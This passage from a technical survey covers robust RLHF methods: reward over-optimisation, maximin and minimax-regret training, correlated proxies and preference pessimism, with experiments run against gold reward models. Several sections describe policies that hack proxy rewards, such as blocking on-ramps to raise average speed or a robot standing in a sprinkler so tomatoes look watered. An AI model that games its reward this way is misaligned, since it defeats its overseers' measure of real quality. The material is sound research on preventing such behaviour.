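A low regret on the options the learner considered may not carry over to other options. Suppose the person prefers the sure 60 to a 65% chance of 100. Choosing the sure 60 then has zero regret, but u(60) could still be anywhere from 0.65 to 1. If the gamble's chance rises to 80%, the regret could be as high as 0.15 for choosing the sure 60 and 0.20 for choosing the gamble, so the learner has to ask again.

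Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a utility they could reuse, because the feasible policies for allocating donor hearts change with the supply of organs, the patients and medical practice. In earlier surveys, researchers often asked people which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the overall results of two hypothetical policies on six measures, including the life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients.

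The method asks up to 30 questions, each comparing two sets of results that are equally good under weights near the centre of the feasible set, so either answer removes a large part of that set. If the weights are still too uncertain, a second phase sorts samples of possible results and uses the order to rule out others without asking about them. The method stops when the estimated weights are within a distance of 0.05 of the true ones. If the answers contain no errors and the utility is a weighted sum, each estimated utility (on a normalised scale) is also within 0.05 of its true value. The option with the highest estimate therefore has a true utility at most 0.10 below that of the best option, whatever the options are.

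The 26 participants answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten random test questions, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 91.2% if we ignore contradictions smaller than 0.1 in utility. The larger contradictions suggest that people sometimes answered inconsistently, or that their preferences weren't exactly weighted sums. More flexible models didn't help. For the 13 participants who explained their answers in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of test answers, while language models that also read the explanations predicted at most 79.2%.

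The participants came from academic communities, and the study excluded people who quit, on average after about eight questions. The results may therefore overstate how well the method works for less patient people.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. In simulations based on US data from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a simple policy that always chose the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieved 92% without using the weights. Most of the improvement over the current policy therefore didn't depend on the 40 questions. The weights had more effect on who received hearts. The trained policy gave transplants to 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 60.8% under the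 simple policy, but gained about 0.1 fewer life years per donor.

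## Training for the worst plausible reward

A learner can't always ask more questions. A developer who trains a language model usually has a fixed set of comparisons and a reward model, and training moves the policy towards responses that the comparisons cover poorly. The developer can still apply maximin by training the policy to do well under the worst plausible reward. This is often equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for moving away from the data.

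### Reward over-optimisation

If a developer trains a policy against a reward model for long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this reward over-optimisation in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. This let them score the trained policy by the same standard that had produced the training labels. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first grew like the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and then declined. Gao's team also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

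Aouad and colleagues derive such a law from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can improve on the reference policy's average reward by more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit applies because a KL budget of K is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K random responses, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about other responses. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about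 2.3 units for each tenfold increase, whatever p is.

This limit explains why the gains stop, but not why they reverse. They reverse because real reward models overrate some responses, and further optimisation favours those responses. If the proxy equalled the average true reward given the comparisons, its scores would be right on average for any response selected with it, and further optimisation would be useless but harmless.

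To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They used each small model to pick the best of n responses, for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n. For the smallest model and error-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns. They used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer with only comparisons can't do.

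### From a worst case to a penalty

The simplest robust method allows for a separate error in each response's score. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, assume that the true reward of response y lies within κ(y) of the estimate r(y). The worst case is then r(y) − κ(y) for every response, whatever the policy. Substituting this into the formula for the trained policy gives

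π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − κ(y))/λ) / Z

In the burn question example, answer x scored 0.847 higher than answer y, and with λ = 1 the policy gave x 70% of the time. If κ is 1.0 for x and 0.2 for y, the gap shrinks to 0.047 and the policy gives x only 51% of the time. The developer can get the same effect without retraining the model by multiplying each answer's existing probability by exp(−κ/λ) and renormalising.

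Ahmed and colleagues calculate κ from the number of comparisons that link each response to the others, directly or through intermediate responses. Poorly connected responses get a larger penalty. In a grid world with uneven data, their method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and violated safety constraints 73% less often. The evidence from language models is weaker because a simplified version left the model's accuracy at predicting preferences unchanged at 58%.

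This method assumes every score could be wrong by the maximum amount at the same time. A more realistic ambiguity set would limit the errors jointly, for example by requiring the proxy to predict the true reward well on average.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps with its cars, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them never arrive.

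*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers the set of all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy reward. It derives, in four steps, the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set.

1. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. This provides the baseline and the unit that maximin needs. Let P be the rescaled proxy. Every possible true reward then has the form R = rP + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with P on that behaviour. Z represents everything that the proxy misses.
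2. For each situation and action, let L be how often the new policy encounters it divided by how often the reference policy does. The new policy's average reward equals the reference policy's average of L·R. If g is the new policy's average proxy reward, its average true reward is r·g + √(1 − r²)·E_ref[L·Z].
3. Split L into its average, 1, a part gP that follows the proxy, and the remainder L − 1 − gP. Since Z is uncorrelated with the first two parts, only the remainder affects E_ref[L·Z]. The variance of L is the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two policies' behaviour, so the variance of the remainder is χ² − g².
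4. The worst Z is the remainder with its sign reversed and its variance scaled to 1. It makes E_ref[L·Z] equal to −√(χ² − g²).

The worst-case reward and the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy are therefore

R* = rP − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − gP) / √(χ² − g²)

improvement ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 1.0 and χ² = 2 is guaranteed to improve the true reward by at least 0.8 − 0.6 · 1 = 0.2 standard deviations. A policy with a gain of 1.5 and χ² = 8 scores higher on the proxy, but its guarantee is 1.2 − 0.6 · 2.40 = −0.24.

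An example with four responses shows why the penalty subtracts g². Suppose the reference policy gives each response a quarter of the time, and the proxy scores them 1, 1, −1 and −1. A policy that gives the first two equally often has g = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty is zero and the guarantee is 0.8. A policy that always gives the first response has the same proxy gain, but χ² = 3 and the guarantee is −0.05. In the worst case for this second policy, the four responses have rewards of −0.05, 1.65, −0.8 and −0.8. These rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, even though the first response is worth slightly less than average. The correlation limits only the average error, so relying on a single response is risky.

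Laidlaw and colleagues had derived a similar guarantee:

improvement ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². (Its abbreviation, ORPO, is also the name of an unrelated method for training on preferences.) The older and newer formulas guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, those with g > √(1 − r²)·√χ², although Liu and colleagues call the older guarantee weak. In the two numerical examples above, the older formula gives 0.19 and −0.25, almost the same as the newer one. The difference is larger for the policy that gives both well-scored responses, where the older formula guarantees only 0.5 and the newer one guarantees 0.8. The two formulas can therefore rank policies differently.

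Both penalties differ from the usual one in RLHF in two ways. First, they use χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours rare responses. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8, but the χ² divergence is about a million.

The second difference matters when a policy takes many steps. The usual penalty compares the trained policy's choices in each situation with the reference policy's, while these methods compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there (the occupancy measure). In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy's choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty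 on choices alone can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

### Where the reference policy never goes

These guarantees cover only policies that take only actions the reference policy sometimes takes. The correlation is an average over the reference policy's behaviour, so actions that policy never takes have zero weight. Such an action could have a true reward of minus a million without changing the correlation, the mean or the variance. In the formula, L is infinite for such an action, and so is χ².

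In practice, both methods only estimate L. They train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculate L from its outputs. If this network has too little training, it can miss rare departures from the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the occupancy-regularised method spent 0.038% of their time on combinations of situation and action that the reference policy never reached. Training the second network for longer reduced this to 0.018%, and the maximin policy spent no measurable time on such combinations.

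In a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the share of unseen behaviour was 0.025% for the occupancy-regularised policy and 0.001% for the maximin policy. If unseen actions had a reward of −10,000, they would lower the policies' rewards by 2.5 and 0.1 standard deviations respectively. The network detected no unseen behaviour in two other environments, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed some.

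### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, the tomato grid world and a language model. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and the insulin proxy favours saving money over the patient's health. The tomato robot can stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. For the language model, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

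| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy led to a lower true reward than the reference policy's in all five environments. The χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the KL penalty on choices in every environment, although its lead on the language model was smaller than the variation between runs. But Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, so the table shows results with ideal tuning, which a developer who can't see the true reward may not match.

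Liu and colleagues compared their maximin method with the occupancy-regularised one on the same five tasks. The last two columns give the worst-case improvement in standard deviations, excluding behaviour that the reference policy never produces.

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, occupancy-regularised | True reward, maximin | Worst case, occupancy-regularised | Worst case, maximin |
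|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In all five environments, the maximin policies had a better worst case, and their true reward was higher than the reference policy's. But protecting against the worst case often meant a lower true reward than occupancy regularisation achieved, as happened in three of the environments.

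However, all the worst-case values are negative. A copy of the reference policy would score 0 under every reward in the set, so the maximin training did not find the policy with the best worst case. The policies it produced were better under the actual reward, but the theory does not guarantee that any of them is an improvement.

### Is maximin too cautious?

The guarantee can be extremely pessimistic about good policies. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and the developer trains the policy by the usual RLHF formula. With r = 0.8, the guaranteed improvement peaks at about 0.34 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.3, and turns negative beyond a divergence of about 0.9. Picking the best of 8,192 responses, as Aouad and colleagues did, corresponds to a divergence of about 8, where the guarantee is around −1,800. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the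 actual improvement there would be 3.2.

The guarantee is so low because the adversary can choose any reward function with the right correlation, including one that penalises exactly the responses the policy has learned to give. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that restricts the reward to weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights.

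This smaller set gave positive guarantees of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. The policies' true rewards were also higher than with the general version, at −675 rather than −750 for traffic and −9.9 rather than −11.0 for the pandemic. But the guarantees depended on having the right features. When Liu and colleagues calculated the worst case using the true reward's features, which include commuting time and political cost, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Narrowing the set therefore makes the method less cautious, but the developer has to know something about what people value.

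### Pessimism from comparisons

When the data consist of comparisons, the developer can build the ambiguity set from every candidate that explains them nearly as well as the best one. Suppose people chose x over y in 70 of 100 comparisons, and the set includes candidates whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum. Choice rates from 60% to 79% are then plausible, so under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, x is better by at least 0.42. If people instead chose x in 7 of 10 comparisons, rates as low as 39% are plausible, so y could be better.

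This kind of pessimism needs coverage, meaning that the comparisons must represent the responses of at least one good policy well. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showing that, when rewards are weighted sums of features and a coverage condition holds, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail even though a pessimistic policy succeeds. The best-fitting reward can overrate a response that appears in few comparisons, whereas a pessimistic learner gives it a low score and avoids it.

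Pessimism can go wrong if the learner models which of two responses people prefer instead of giving each response a score. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. People always prefer the first to the second, and no one has compared the third with either. The learner wants a policy that does well against any opponent under the worst plausible preferences. An opponent that gives the third response might always beat the first, but would only tie with a learner that also gives the third. The learner's best strategy is therefore to give the first response half the time and the third the other half, even though it has no data on the third. This guarantees it a win rate of 25%.

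Gupta and colleagues solve this by restricting the opponent to covered policies. Plausible preference models may disagree about these policies' responses at most C times as much as they do about the responses in the data, where both disagreements are average squared differences. Every policy that gives no response more than √C times as often as the data-collecting policy qualifies. The learner's policy then wins at least

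1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of its comparisons against any covered policy, where ε is how much the plausible models disagree on average about the data. With C = 4 and ε = 0.0001, this is 46%. In the example, the learner now always gives the first response. The guarantee doesn't cover opponents outside the set, so an uncovered response might still be much better.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues approximate this rule with an algorithm called P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimisation). If we write ν for the weight of the last term, its objective is

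p(π, π̄) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ν · KL_data(p_fit ‖ p)

Here p(π, π̄) is the predicted rate at which the policy π beats an average of its earlier versions, π̄. Training updates the policy to raise the objective and the preference model p to lower it. The last term grows as p moves away from the fitted model p_fit on the comparison data, so it keeps p close to p_fit there but lets p become pessimistic elsewhere. (The published formula subtracts this term, which would let p lower the objective by moving away from p_fit.) A second algorithm, PRPO, does the same with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Neither algorithm has the full guarantee, because the approximation is an upper bound on the original objective, and maximising an upper bound doesn't necessarily maximise the objective itself.

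Gupta and colleagues tested P3O and PRPO on summarising posts and on helpful dialogue, using another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the judge. On summarisation, both beat the reference policy more often than DPO and other non-pessimistic methods did, and their quality held up as training continued, while DPO's fell substantially. In dialogue, a standard reward-based method learned to format nearly all its responses as lists, and they were 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. A non-pessimistic method that used a preference model also produced long responses, but it did as well as P3O and PRPO until the judge's prompt also called for concise answers. The measured benefit of pessimism therefore depends on how the judge treats length.

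### Choosing the size of the set

The size of the set depends on r in the correlation methods and on ν in P3O, where a smaller ν allows more pessimism. Gupta and colleagues tuned each method for the best score from the judge. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best worst case. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. For the tomatoes, r = 0.2 gave a better worst case on familiar behaviour than their choice of 0.4, but the resulting policy spent about 200 times as long on unfamiliar behaviour.

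Performance depends heavily on the choice of r. In the traffic simulation, the maximin policy earned a higher true reward than the reference policy at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, and a lower one at the other seven values. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low values to excessive caution. But caution alone would lead the policy to copy the reference policy and match its score, so errors in training or in the estimate of L probably contributed.

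A developer can also estimate r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If 100 independent measurements show a correlation of 0.8, a 95% confidence interval is 0.716 to 0.861. Using the lower end is safe for any policy that improves the proxy reward, because the policy's guaranteed improvement rises with r. But in the example with a proxy gain of 1.0 and χ² = 2, doing so reduces the guaranteed improvement from 0.2 to 0.02.

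The estimate requires numerical measurements of the true reward, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. If the developer can't get these measurements, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all plausible values of r, though they haven't tested this.

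## Training for the smallest worst-case regret

Training for minimax regret is often less cautious than maximin training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) studies this approach for decisions under uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues apply it to RLHF. Many regret problems are too hard to compute, but the one Wang and colleagues study can be solved exactly for a single prompt with a known list of possible responses. Training a language model requires several approximations to that solution.

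### One problem per prompt

Distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) starts from an estimated probability distribution over reward functions. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of this estimate. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in the rewards that turns one distribution into the other.

The developer commits to one policy before knowing which reward applies, so the policy's expected value equals its value under the average reward. The ambiguity set therefore reduces to a set of average rewards around the proxy reward. The guarantee also covers only the average across users. Suppose half of all users value answer x at 1 and answer y at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Both answers average 0.5, so always giving x has zero regret, even though half the users value x at 0.

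The problem also splits by prompt. If each prompt has its own error budget and the policy can treat each prompt independently, the overall worst-case regret is the average of the worst-case regrets for the individual prompts. Suppose a prompt has n possible responses, with proxy scores r₁ to rₙ. The main version of DRRO allows all true average rewards s₁ to sₙ that satisfy

|s₁ − r₁| + … + |sₙ − rₙ| ≤ δ

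The budget δ therefore limits the total error over all the responses to that prompt.

### The worst reward for a policy

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy gives response i. In the worst case, an adversary picks the true rewards and a rival policy. For any rewards, the best rival always gives a single response, so the adversary only needs to choose that response i and how to use the budget.

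Raising that response's reward by δ adds δ to the rival's value but only δpᵢ to the policy's, so the regret grows by δ(1 − pᵢ). Lowering the reward of another response j would add δpⱼ, which is never more than that. The worst-case regret is therefore

max over i of [ rᵢ + δ(1 − pᵢ) ] − (p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ)

The most threatening response is the one with the largest rᵢ − δpᵢ, which means a high score and a low probability.

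Suppose the proxy scores three responses 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ = 0.5. If the policy always gives the first response, the adversary raises the second response's score to 1.3, and the regret is 0.30. If the policy gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%, its proxy value is 0.94. Raising the first response's score to 1.5 increases the policy's value to 1.29, and raising the second's to 1.3 increases it to 1.09. The regret is 0.21 in both cases, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

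### The water-filling rule

For any list of responses, ordered from the highest proxy score to the lowest, the best policy gives each response after the first the probability

pᵢ = (rᵢ − t)/δ if rᵢ is above t, and 0 otherwise

The first response gets the remaining probability. The rule lowers every threat rᵢ − δpᵢ to the level t or below, which is why Wang and colleagues compare it to filling a container with water.

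The level t is the lowest that meets two conditions. The amounts by which scores exceed t, including the first response's, must add up to no more than δ, or there would not be enough probability to cover them. The gaps between the top score and the other scores above t must also add up to no more than δ. This second condition balances two effects of lowering t, which reduces the worst threat but moves probability to responses with lower scores.

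In the example, the first condition gives (1.0 − t) + (0.8 − t) = 0.5, so t = 0.65. The only gap is 0.2, so the second condition holds too. The second response gets (0.8 − 0.65)/0.5 = 0.3. Other budgets give these results:

| Budget δ | Regret-robust policy | Its worst-case regret | Worst-case regret of always giving the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.70, 0.30, 0) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
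| 1.4 | (0.57, 0.43, 0) | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 20 | (0.35, 0.34, 0.31) | 13.32 | 19.80 |

As δ approaches zero, the policy always gives the top-scoring response. In this example it already does so at δ = 0.2, because the adversary can't push the second response above the first. When δ is large enough for every response to get some probability, the rule becomes

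pᵢ = 1/n + (rᵢ − r̄)/δ

where r̄ is the average score, so the policy approaches equal probabilities as δ grows. (Wang and colleagues say that every response gets some probability once δ exceeds the sum of all the scores' distances from the lowest one. This overlooks the second condition. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and δ = 1.5, their theorem still always gives the first response.)

A language model that gave all possible responses equal probability would produce random text. The penalties in the previous section return a very cautious learner to the reference policy, but a very large δ in this rule does not.

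### How it differs from maximin

Under the same ambiguity set, a maximin adversary lowers the reward of the policy's most likely response by δ. The maximin policy therefore spreads its probability evenly over some number of top-scoring responses. In the example, it chooses each of the first two responses half the time, and it would do the same if their scores were swapped.

| Policy (δ = 0.5) | Proxy value | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
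|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Regret-robust (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Maximin (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret-robust policy has at least as high a true value as the maximin policy. With true rewards of 1.0, 0.1 and 0, for example, the regret-robust policy is worth 0.73 and the maximin policy 0.55. But always giving the proxy's top response is worth 1.0, so the theorem covers only cases where hedging was unnecessary. If the proxy swaps the top two responses, so that the true rewards are 0.1, 1.0 and 0, the maximin policy is still worth 0.55, while the regret-robust policy is worth 0.37 and always giving the proxy's top response is worth 0.1.

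The contrast also depends on the shape of the ambiguity set. Suppose each score can separately be wrong by up to 0.25. Wang and colleagues show that this leads to the same regret-robust policy as a total budget of 0.5. Maximin, however, now subtracts 0.25 from every score, so it always gives the first response instead of hedging.

The baseline also affects the result. With the original set and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, maximizing the worst-case gain over the reference yields the policy (0.67, 0.33, 0), which is very close to the regret-robust one. Maximin ignores the order of the top two responses only when it uses a total error budget and measures value from zero.

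Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, object that minimising regret can give less protection in the worst case than trusting the estimate. In the example with separate errors of up to 0.25, always giving the first response guarantees a value of 0.75. The regret-robust policy guarantees only 0.69, but it loses less if the second response turns out to be better. The objection doesn't apply with a total error budget, because the water-filling rule hedges only with responses whose scores are within δ of the top one, and its worst-case value is never below that of always giving the first response.

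Kurtz and van Parys also point out that modern machine-learning predictions rarely come with reliable error bounds, so nobody knows how large the set should be. Their alternative compares a decision's worst case with the best achievable worst case and limits the difference for every possible size of error at once.

Minimizing worst-case regret also has an advantage over maximin when many plausible policies give the same rarely compared response about equally often. Suppose a response makes up 1% of the comparison data, the best policy gives it 50% of the time, and every plausible rival gives it between 48% and 52% of the time. An error in the response's score then hardly affects which policy is better. Wang and colleagues' bound on maximin's regret grows with the ratio of 50% to 1%. Their bound for DRRO grows with the ratio of the 2-point difference to 1%, which is 25 times smaller. The advantage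 disappears if some plausible rival never gives the response.

### From the rule to a training algorithm

DRRO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, and changes only the scores given to responses. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, 16 in the main experiment, and scores them with the reward model. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the responses with positive results more likely.

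If the list of responses is short, the exact correction adds δ to the score of the most threatening response. In the example, when the policy always gives the first response, the second response's training score rises from 0.8 to 1.3. Training therefore shifts probability towards the second response, and the two threats are equal at a 70/30 split.

This bonus for promising but unlikely responses contrasts with the usual pessimistic correction, which penalises responses whose reward is uncertain. For normally distributed uncertainty about the reward, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a penalty equal to the variance divided by 2λ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty.

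A language model has too many possible responses to search for the most threatening one. Wang and colleagues therefore use a soft maximum, which divides the bonus among all responses in proportion to exp((rᵢ − δpᵢ)/τ). A higher temperature τ spreads the bonus more evenly. Using the soft maximum changes the objective by at most τ ln n, where n is the number of possible responses. With their τ of 2, this bound is 5.5 even for 16 possible responses. That is more than any improvement in reward they measured, so the bound doesn't show that the soft objective is close to the exact one. A lower τ would tighten the bound but make the next step less reliable.

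That next step estimates each response's share of the bonus from the sampled group and corrects for likely responses being sampled more often. Because the probability of a whole response is tiny, the algorithm rescales the group's probabilities to add up to one and adjusts the budget to match. The rescaling assumes that all possible responses are about equally likely, which is far from true. If the average token probabilities of two 128-token responses differ by 10%, the probabilities of the whole responses differ by a factor of about 200,000.

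Such differences nearly eliminate the bonus in the published formula. In a group of two responses with equal scores, a rescaled budget of 5 and τ = 2, each response gets a bonus of 2.5 if they are equally likely, but neither gets more than 0.01 if one is 999 times as likely as the other. Unless the code evens out the probabilities in some other way, the soft version of DRRO may often be close to plain GRPO.

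The last approximation concerns the size of the budget. Reward models tend to become less reliable as the policy moves away from its reference, so Wang and colleagues let the budget grow in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. They justify this with an exact inequality that holds for any positive number c:

average error ≤ (KL divergence + C)/c

Here C depends on the reward model's unknown errors on the reference policy's responses, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant. The inequality also limits the average error on the responses the policy gives, while δ limits the total error over all possible responses. The growing budget is therefore a reasonable heuristic, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover a neural network that shares parameters across prompts, because such a network can't choose its probabilities for each prompt independently.

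### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. They then used its labels on 20,000 pairs of responses to train a smaller proxy reward model with 184 million parameters. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

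Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest average gold reward, measured as an improvement over the untrained policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO (an older method with a learned value estimate) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
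| DRRO, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble of reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO (discourages unfamiliar responses) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM (penalises unusual internal representations) | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The full version of DRRO had the highest gold score, 0.16 above GRPO's. If the gold scores were Bradley-Terry utilities with β = 1, this lead would mean that people preferred its responses to GRPO's about 54% of the time. The version that gives the whole bonus to one sampled response did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so the regret correction alone wasn't enough to beat ordinary training. In a separate comparison of DRRO variants, both the soft bonus and the growing budget improved the results.

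Tuning may also explain part of DRRO's lead. Wang and colleagues never used the gold reward to update a policy, but they did use it to tune DRRO. They tried 20 combinations of temperature and budget growth for the full version, but report only one setting for each rival safeguard. Those safeguards all did worse than GRPO without any safeguard, which makes them weak baselines. The ensembles were also disadvantaged because they combined five other small reward models instead of using the main proxy.

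DRRO's lead over maximin is much larger, at 0.64. The maximin run had a fixed budget, so DRRO's simpler version is arguably the fairer comparison, and it was still ahead by 0.38. Wang and colleagues conclude that maximin is too pessimistic. However, an overcautious policy should have stayed closer to the reference or gained less proxy reward, whereas the maximin policy moved about as far from the reference as the full DRRO policy and gained as much proxy reward. Its responses still scored lower under the gold model. One possible reason is that the maximin correction penalises the most likely response even when it is good.

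The result is good evidence against this version of maximin, which measures value from zero instead of from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues didn't test P3O or the methods based on correlated proxies.

Wang and colleagues found that the results also depended on the quality of the proxy. DRRO's advantage was clearest with the main proxy. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed similarly because there was little error left to correct. A weaker proxy, with 73.6% agreement, made over-optimisation more severe.

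*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested regret in a different setting, where an agent can learn a proxy goal because few training levels distinguish it from the true one. An adversary chose levels on which the agent had high regret. In an environment called Cheese in the Corner, where 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the two goals, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the true goal, while random sampling of levels did not. The result shows that an adversary can use regret to find informative situations, but it provides little evidence about training on a wrong reward, because these agents trained on the true one.

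### What a gold reward model can show

Researchers use gold reward models because human feedback is expensive and these experiments must score every method throughout training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a small model that imitates a powerful one can simulate a reward model that imitates people. Wang and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that DRRO can work despite a gap between a reward model and the standard used to label its training data.

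However, the gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for human utility. Its developer, sileod, reports in *Reward model based deberta-v3-large-tasksource-nli* that it picks the response people preferred in 75.16% of validation pairs. The figure for the larger proxy from the last part of the experiment is 69.25%. The two models agreed on 95.2% of Wang and colleagues' pairs, far more often than either agrees with people. Those pairs were different from the validation pairs, but the figures suggest that reward models can share errors. A policy that exploits a shared error would earn a higher gold reward without giving people anything better.

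*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in its experiments. The gold model and the proxies come from the same model family, so part of the measured advantage could reflect preferences they share. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

A gold model also scores every response by one consistent function, so the simulation includes no careless labelers, cyclic preferences or disagreement between people. A blind comparison by human raters would be a better test of whether DRRO improves on GRPO. If the true rate of preference for DRRO is 54%, the test would need about 1,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

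## Wrong reward models and corrupted labels

Experiments with gold reward models leave out two problems that occur in real data. People's choices may not fit any reward model the developer considers, and some recorded choices may be mistakes.

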